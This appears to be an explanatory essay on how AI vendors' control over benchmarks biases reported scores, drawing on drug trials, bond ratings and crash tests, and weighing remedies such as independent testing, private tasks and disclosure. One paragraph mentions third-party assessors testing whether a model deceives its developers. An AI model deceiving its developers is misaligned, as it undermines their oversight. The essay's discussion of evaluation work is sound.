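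Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the sponsor's product worked well (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), according to a review covered in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial* (2017). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked well, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would too. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The first ratio was similar (1.24) in an earlier edition of the review, which AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* summarises.

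By the usual measures, sponsored studies were at least as careful as other studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reports no difference between the two groups in how well they randomised patients, followed them up or avoided selective reporting of outcomes. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard assessments of study quality could not explain the bias. However, they found that sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less often with the studies' own results.

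An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, suggested two explanations for why sponsored trials tend to favour the sponsor's drug, both of which a quality checklist can easily miss. The sponsor may compare its drug with an unsuitable alternative, or trials with disappointing results may never be published. For example, a trial might compare a new painkiller with too low a dose of an old one. Even if the trial were perfectly randomised and blinded, it would mislead a doctor choosing between the two drugs at their normal doses.

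Even without bias, sponsored trials might succeed more often, because companies have good reason to drop weak drugs early and pay for large trials of promising ones. Nobody randomly assigned sponsors to trials, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. But a better choice of drugs wouldn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies fit their results less well.

Medicine has since introduced mandatory study registries and stricter limits on conflicts of interest. A registry lets outsiders see that a trial took place even if its results are never published. Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane reviewers, said in 2017 that there was still no validated way to detect the subtler biases that come with sponsorship.

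AI vendors can produce similar biases even with a well-run test. OpenAI's uneven MMLU comparison between GPT-4o and its rivals resembles the painkiller trial. Buyers also had no registry where they could have looked up Meta's private versions on Chatbot Arena. Checklists such as Stanford HAI's can help people find poorly made benchmarks, but a vendor could satisfy every item and still choose tasks or opponents that suit its product.

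### Bond ratings that the borrower pays for

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The big American agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) did not do so until 1974. For four years, the two agencies graded the same bonds under different payment systems.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this period to study how charging issuers affects ratings. They compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Changes in the economy can't easily explain this, since they would have affected both agencies' ratings.

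S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a category. This lowered a typical issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974. The ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, where the issuer probably paid a larger fee or had more to gain from a better rating.

Defenders of the agencies reply that an agency can sell ratings only as long as investors believe them, so no single fee is worth the damage to its reputation. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* sets out this argument but notes that several studies have found higher ratings where issuers pay. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more direct defense. It reports that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging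 issuers, which suggests that the higher ratings contained more information.

Both findings can be true. Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's ratings with Moody's, so they can't tell whether S&P was too strict before 1974 or too generous afterwards. A company that pays for its rating may share information that helps the agency judge it. But better information should lower some ratings and raise others, and it doesn't obviously explain why ratings rose only for the bonds with the strongest conflicts of interest.

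Reputation probably restrains testers somewhat, and it may help explain why Epoch AI published its low FrontierMath result for o3. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, yet most auditors there still reported unreliably. They also point out that the US credit rating business has very few firms, which should make reputation especially valuable, but that its ratings were still unreliable before the financial crisis.

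Investors can eventually compare a bond's rating with whether the borrower repaid, but no similar event shows everyone whether an AI benchmark score was right. A tester can therefore be too generous for years without damaging its reputation.

Charging buyers instead of sellers would not remove every conflict of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which raters leaned towards ratings that suited their client's investment. They did so less when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the rating. An AI testing firm funded by subscriptions could face similar pressure from a large customer already committed to one vendor.

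### Where the parallels fail

Cars, drugs and factories have to meet a regulator's standard, so an honest test can push companies to improve. In the Gujarat experiment, the factories with the most to fear from the regulator cut their pollution. An AI vendor with a poor benchmark score usually risks only lost sales. It is also harder to say when an AI vendor has cheated. Volkswagen broke the law because the law defined the test, but a vendor that fills a benchmark with tasks its own product handles well has generally broken no rule.

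Regulators also have the advantage of measuring physical quantities, so two competent engineers who sample the same chimney in the same week should get similar readings. METR's study of maintainers showed that competent programmers may disagree about whether a code fix is good enough. A second opinion on an AI product is therefore useful, but it can't settle a dispute as firmly as a second pollution reading.

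AI tests also become outdated much faster. SPEC (2026) plans to stop accepting submissions for its CPU 2017 benchmarks in November 2026, about nine years after releasing them. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than five months after making it, and Cursor published scores on five versions of its benchmark within a year. The slow methods that exposed problems in other industries would often produce results too late to be useful for AI. The ICCT's report of June 2026 relies on data from fuel monitors in cars registered no later than 2023, and three years is a long time to wait for results on an AI model. However, a biased AI test may mislead people for less time, because buyers soon move on to another test.

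Many AI buyers can run their own trials, which patients and most bondholders can't. A company can give two coding assistants the same twenty bugs and know within days which one fixed more. Buyers of large computers can similarly time their own programs before ordering. If enough customers test products themselves, a vendor gains less from an inflated score.

Car buyers could also check fuel figures, at least after the purchase. Drivers have logged the consumption of hundreds of thousands of vehicles on the German website, but the official figures still became less realistic every year until the test changed. Carmakers had to meet their legal targets in the laboratory, so they had a strong reason to lower the official number regardless of what drivers found on the road. AI vendors may do the same if large contracts or investment depend on a published score, even when experienced customers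 no longer believe it.

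## What would make measured quality less dependent on the vendor?

Remedies range from disclosure rules, which leave all six points of control with the vendor, to a buyer's own trial, which gives that buyer all six. Outside organisations already run many tests, but usually on tasks that someone else wrote. A shared testing body could take over nearly all of the vendor's control, but AI developers have not set one up.

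| Remedy | Control it takes from the vendor | What the vendor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | Running, grading, choosing which results to publish | Write, fund and revise the tasks |
| Private tasks held by an outsider | Writing and revising the tasks | Refuse to take part |
| A shared testing body | Potentially all six points | Tune its product to the test |
| Disclosure rules | None | Anything it is willing to disclose |
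| A buyer's own trial | All six, for that buyer | Forbid the buyer to publish the results |
| Consumer law | None in advance | Choose flattering tests, if its claims are not misleading |

### Independent runs

When Epoch AI or Artificial Analysis tests a product, the vendor no longer decides how many attempts to allow or which harness a rival gets, and it can't hide a bad result. In Donahue's comparison, developers' scores were on average about five points higher than independent ones. That gap is the likely size of the benefit, though mismatched settings may explain some of it.

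Running a test can be cheap. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) tested eleven AI systems on 128 office tasks for $245.99 in usage fees. Testing on long coding jobs costs far more. At the $17.32 per task that Cursor measured for Fable 5, one run of 500 tasks would cost about $8,700, and a careful tester would want several runs.

Independent testers also have to decide how far to standardise their tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises them to grade every model's answers in the same way, but to allow different prompts if they want to know the most each model can do. A vendor may fairly object that a neutral harness understates the quality of a product built for a different harness. The tester can respond by publishing the results from both.

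Even a neutral tester may measure something other than what a customer buys, because several companies may sell access to the same downloadable model, each on its own servers. Stenstrom and colleagues tested one such model through three providers and got scores of 26, 62 and 68 out of 100. The lowest-scoring provider rejected requests with more than four images, while some tasks needed thirteen. Each score came from a single run, so the gap between 62 and 68 may be partly luck. Still, a single score for the model would have hidden the image limit.

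When an independent tester runs a vendor's benchmark, the vendor has still chosen the tasks. Epoch's results on SWE-bench Verified use bug fixes that OpenAI selected, and the independent version of GDPval uses tasks that OpenAI commissioned. A tester that combines benchmarks into an index also chooses which ones to include. When Artificial Analysis replaced one coding test in its index with another, Codex gained 11 points.

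### Testers who sell to the companies they rate

Independent testers need funding, and some of it comes from AI companies. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions and commissioned benchmarking to customers that include AI companies, and OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath. Neither fact shows that a score is wrong. But Standard & Poor's bond ratings rose slightly when it began charging the companies it rated, and a similarly small shift in an AI score would be hard for a reader to notice.

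The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has published minimum conditions for third-party evaluations that cover independence, access and transparency. For a product score, independence should at least mean that the tester's fee doesn't depend on the result and that the vendor can't block publication. Access should mean testing the version that customers get, which would have ruled out Meta's special version of Llama 4. Transparency should include disclosing who paid for the evaluation.

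Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted some conditions of this kind. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

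These assessors examine risk more than product quality. They may test whether a model deceives its developers or whether a safety claim holds up, but nobody has asked them to check the coding scores in a launch post. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes third-party assessment as a way to confirm claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations". Still, the arrangements show that a company can give outsiders access before a launch without giving up its secrets, which vendors might otherwise call impractical.

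A pooled fund would make testers less dependent on any one customer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money. The Gujarat experiment also used a central fund, but combined it with randomly assigned auditors and repeat readings. If the companies' own forum both held the money and chose the testers, testers would still depend on vendors as a group.

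Testers also need some privacy from the vendor. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without such privacy, outsiders can't fully trust a tester's independence or results. A vendor that can recognise the tester's account can read the questions, and could in principle give that account a better version of the product. Buying access as an ordinary customer, under a name the vendor doesn't know, is a cheap partial defence.

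### Private tasks, public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose dividing a benchmark in two, so that its questions can stay secret without hiding what the score means. Its content (the questions, answers, marking rules and scoring formula) would stay private. The public would see its design, which states what the test is supposed to measure and gives the evidence that it does.

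The College Board keeps current questions on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. An equivalent study for a coding benchmark might check whether maintainers accept more code changes from products with higher scores. Keeping the questions secret is harder with AI, though, because the company whose servers run the model can store them.

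NIST avoided this problem in its face recognition tests. Vendors submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them all in the same environment on images that it keeps private, often even after the test is over. It publishes detailed results, including differences in error rates between demographic groups. Truong and colleagues attribute much of the tests' authority to the fact that NIST has nothing to sell. But NIST could grade the answers without much argument because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. There is much less agreement about whether a legal memo is good enough to send to a client.

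None of the AI benchmarks in the paper's other case studies fully combines private content with public design. Stanford's HELM publishes nearly everything, which makes it easy to check but also to train on. Chatbot Arena gets fresh questions from its visitors, but companies know how it calculates ratings and can optimise for them. Scale AI keeps the test sets for its SEAL leaderboards private, but it also sells training data to developers, so its tests may resemble the material its clients have trained on.

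Economic theory gives another reason to keep part of a test hidden. Truong and colleagues cite a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an employer announces two possible sets of weights and picks one at random. In the earlier example of a coding assistant, suppose a tester tosses a coin to decide whether working repairs get a weight of 0.9 and maintainable code 0.1, or the reverse. A vendor that puts nearly all its 100 units of effort into working repairs scores 90.6 if repairs get the higher weight and 19.9 if they don't, an average of 55.2. An even split scores 70.7 either way, and it is also best for users. Random weighting no longer encourages an even split if the vendor owns the test, because the vendor then knows which weights were chosen.

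This argument supports private tests run by outsiders much more than it supports CursorBench. Even outsiders' private tests may reward the wrong things, as some did in Dave and colleagues' simulated market. Truong and colleagues support their proposal with theory and case studies, but they don't measure how much better such tests predict what users get. They acknowledge that some critics would publish everything and keep adding new questions, while others would accept less openness in return for a cleaner result.

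In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme in which it acts as a neutral host for private data. Organisations contribute unpublished datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST plans a public leaderboard that names each model and gives a margin of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. Participation is voluntary, and PYMNTS reports that the programme will first cover models that work with both images and text. For now, it offers very little help to someone choosing a coding assistant.

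Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose replacing a benchmark's single owner with a network of contributors. In their prototype, PeerBench, contributors first publish a digital fingerprint of each question and answer, which doesn't reveal the text but would expose any later change to it. Models take the test in a sealed environment. Some questions are retired after every round, and outsiders can then inspect them. The system needs a permanent supply of new questions and a network of reviewers, who might collude or lose interest.

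The way questions are selected can bias even a secret, independent test. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, because its organisers kept only questions that certain existing models had failed. This puts those models at a disadvantage against any model that wasn't used to filter the questions. In an extreme example from Wohnig and colleagues, two models each solve half of all tasks, but the test contains only tasks that the first solves and the second fails. The first model scores 100% and the second 0%, although they are equally good. If the organisers published how they chose the questions, readers could spot this bias without seeing the questions themselves.

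### A testing body for the whole industry

In May 2026, the person who wrote OpenAI's post withdrawing SWE-bench Verified proposed that outside organisations produce all the scores in launch announcements. Developers were changing their methods too often for readers to compare results. For example, Anthropic apparently averaged five SWE-bench Verified runs with reasoning turned off for Claude Opus 4.5, then 25 runs with reasoning on for Opus 4.6.

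Under the proposal, a company would give the testers access to a near-final model at least a week before release. The testers would run it in a standard harness, and also in the company's own harness if the company wished, and publish both scores on launch day. The testers would ideally be nonprofits funded by companies, governments and donors. No funder would be indispensable, and no AI company would have a board seat. The testers could also run vendors' private tests on rivals' models, which would let somebody other than Cognition produce a FrontierCode score.

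The plan has two gaps. Companies would tell the tester which benchmarks to run, so a vendor could still avoid tests it expected to fail, although it couldn't hide the result of one it had requested. A fixed list of tests for each type of product would mostly fix this. The tester would also have to confirm that customers later received the model it had tested, which is difficult, according to the proposal. OpenAI, for example, changed o3 between announcing it and releasing it.

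Euro NCAP, the precedent for independent testing, has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers at first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Testing is voluntary, but carmakers take part because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP has made its tests harder several times, and it tells buyers that they can't compare ratings from different periods. Cursor gives readers a similar warning by numbering the versions of its test, but it decides when to change the test and also sells some of the models being tested.

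Crash tests also show that Goodhart's law still applies when the evaluator is independent. In 2012 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, introduced a test that struck the front corner on the driver's side. Carmakers strengthened that side. When the institute tried the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one did equally well. The institute then began rating the passenger side too. Drivers were still better protected than before, and the institute, which sells no cars, had both the freedom and the motive to check the side carmakers had neglected.

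AI companies' reasons to join are less clear. A company that leads under its own settings has little to gain from a common test. Under the proposal, the first company to submit might make the others' refusal look suspicious, and large buyers could require an independent score before signing a contract. The buyer requirement seems stronger because it doesn't depend on embarrassment. NIST already has an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of US federal agencies, evaluate AI during procurement.

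### Saying who produced the score

An easier reform is to publish each score with the details a buyer would want: who wrote the tasks, who paid for them, who ran and graded the test, which version of the product was tested, and how many tasks and attempts the score is based on. Vendors already have most of this information, yet the scores they publish often lack even the basic settings, as the data collected for Evaluation Cards showed.

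NIST published draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026 and asked for comments by the end of March. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends that testers write down what they want to measure and whether a benchmark measures it directly or only as a proxy. It also recommends that they report a margin of error and avoid claims that go beyond the test. The draft treats internet access during a test as an important choice because a model may look up the answers. Cursor studied this problem on SWE-bench Pro.

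Public bodies are also working out what information readers need. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating which opportunities or risks a test addresses and what kind of user it represents. NIST's July 2026 draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), offers standard forms for public documents about AI.

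NIST's practices are voluntary, and a vendor could follow them closely and still choose tasks that suit its product. Disclosure helps only if people read it. OpenAI disclosed GPT-4o's more generous test conditions in a caption, but most people who saw the chart probably remembered only the bars. A label would work better if trackers printed "run by the vendor" next to the score, since many readers see the score in a table and never open the original announcement.

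### How many tasks does a buyer need?

A buyer that writes its own test controls all six points. It can use its own code or documents, which no vendor has trained on, and count only the results it would accept. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build such assessments.

Luck can decide the result when a firm compares products on only a few tasks. Suppose one coding assistant solves 75% of a firm's tasks in the long run and another solves 70%. If the firm gives each of them 20 tasks, the better assistant will solve more only about 57% of the time. The worse one will solve more about 30% of the time, and the rest will be ties. The firm will therefore learn very little from the test about which one to buy.

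To find the number it needs, start with the variance of a single pass-or-fail result, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a success rate of *p*. For these two products the variances are 0.1875 and 0.21. With *n* separate tasks for each, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√((0.1875 + 0.21)/*n*)

With 100 tasks each, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points, more than the 5-point difference the firm is looking for. A difference is conventionally called statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. For the measured difference to have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.8 standard errors gives *n* ≈ 1,250 tasks each.

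| Long-run success rates | Tasks needed for each product |
|---|---|
| 75% and 70% | about 1,250 |
| 75% and 65% | about 325 |
| 75% and 50% | about 55 |

The firm can save work by giving both products the same tasks, because only tasks that one solves and the other fails help show which is better. If the better assistant alone solves 10% of the tasks and the worse one alone solves 5%, about 460 tasks are enough. Better statistics can also help. NIST analysed 22 models on three benchmarks with a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. In many cases, the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

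Even 460 tasks are too many for most small firms. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to check each result, grading both products takes 230 hours, nearly six weeks of full-time work, and the firm has to collect the tasks first. One of the products may well have changed by then. A firm with five programmers would probably lose more from the trial than from choosing the slightly worse assistant.

Small buyers can therefore supplement public measures with their own tests but not replace them. A trial of 55 tasks should expose a product far worse than its score implies, and a few days of use will show whether the staff can tolerate it. For finer comparisons, they depend on someone who can spread the cost of a large test over thousands of readers. Professional testers also struggle with small differences. In the *IB²* results, the top two systems differed by 0.97 points, with a 95% interval 6.4 points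 wide. Stenstrom and colleagues therefore report groups of systems that the test can't reliably separate, instead of a strict ranking.

### Contracts that forbid publishing the results

Buyers could share the work by publishing their trials, but some software contracts prohibit this. The practice began with database software. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, helped write a benchmark on which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle later added a licence term forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. Other database companies copied it, and engineers still call such terms "DeWitt clauses".

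Vendors have a reasonable argument for being able to veto the publication of test results, since a careless tester or a rival can make a database look slow by configuring it badly. But a company with a veto will mostly use it on results it dislikes, including accurate ones, so readers see a biased selection. The vendor therefore controls reporting even when it had no part in the test.

Some companies have since dropped or softened the ban. In 2021 the data company Databricks removed it from its terms and added a rule that any competitor benchmarking Databricks must accept being benchmarked in return. Courts have occasionally intervened too. In 2003 a New York court stopped the maker of McAfee antivirus software from using a notice that forbade customers to publish reviews or test results without the company's consent. The court objected to the notice's misleading wording, so the decision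 did not invalidate all such clauses.

Outright bans on benchmarking seem uncommon among the best-known AI services, but they exist. In August and September 2026, Stenstrom and colleagues read the public terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and the other providers they had used. One provider expressly prohibited benchmarking, and they withheld its name. It had produced the highest of the three scores for the model they tested through different providers. The ban therefore hid a good result and left customers unable to tell which provider to choose. Large customers often sign private contracts, which may have stricter terms.

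Removing these clauses would do vendors little harm if testers had to publish their settings and give the vendor a chance to reply. Vendors could still refuse testers access, as Thomson Reuters at first did with its Westlaw tool. A public buyer could address both problems by making the right to test the product and publish the results a condition of the sale.

### When regulators check the number

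Regulators can use consumer law to challenge a vendor's accuracy claim after customers have relied on it. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of misleading people about its AI Content Detector, which was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy. The FTC said that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, which is little better than guessing if half the texts come from AI.

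According to the FTC, Workado had sold the tool for uses such as checking blog posts, but the underlying model worked well only on academic writing. A benchmark whose tasks don't match its name has the same fault, though it is rarely this clear. The final order, approved that August, bars Workado from making accuracy claims about such products without reliable evidence. It also required Workado to write to customers about the case, but imposed no fine.

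Texas dealt with a harder case in September 2024. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a product that used AI to summarise patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate", a measure it had devised itself, of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said its rate was accurate. The state published no tested figure for comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate was wrong, or by how much.

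A hospital would have had little chance of checking the claim. Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would have to read about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. They would also need to know what Pieces counted as severe. The settlement dealt with the second problem. For five years, if Pieces advertises such a measure, it must either explain what the measure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings.

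Both cases concerned a specific number that a regulator could call false or unsupported. A vendor that accurately reports only the four benchmarks it won out of eleven is much harder to pursue, because a regulator would have to show that the omission misled customers. Workado could in principle have avoided its case by advertising 98% accuracy "on academic writing", provided it had the evidence, but a blogger who overlooked the qualifier might still have bought the tool.
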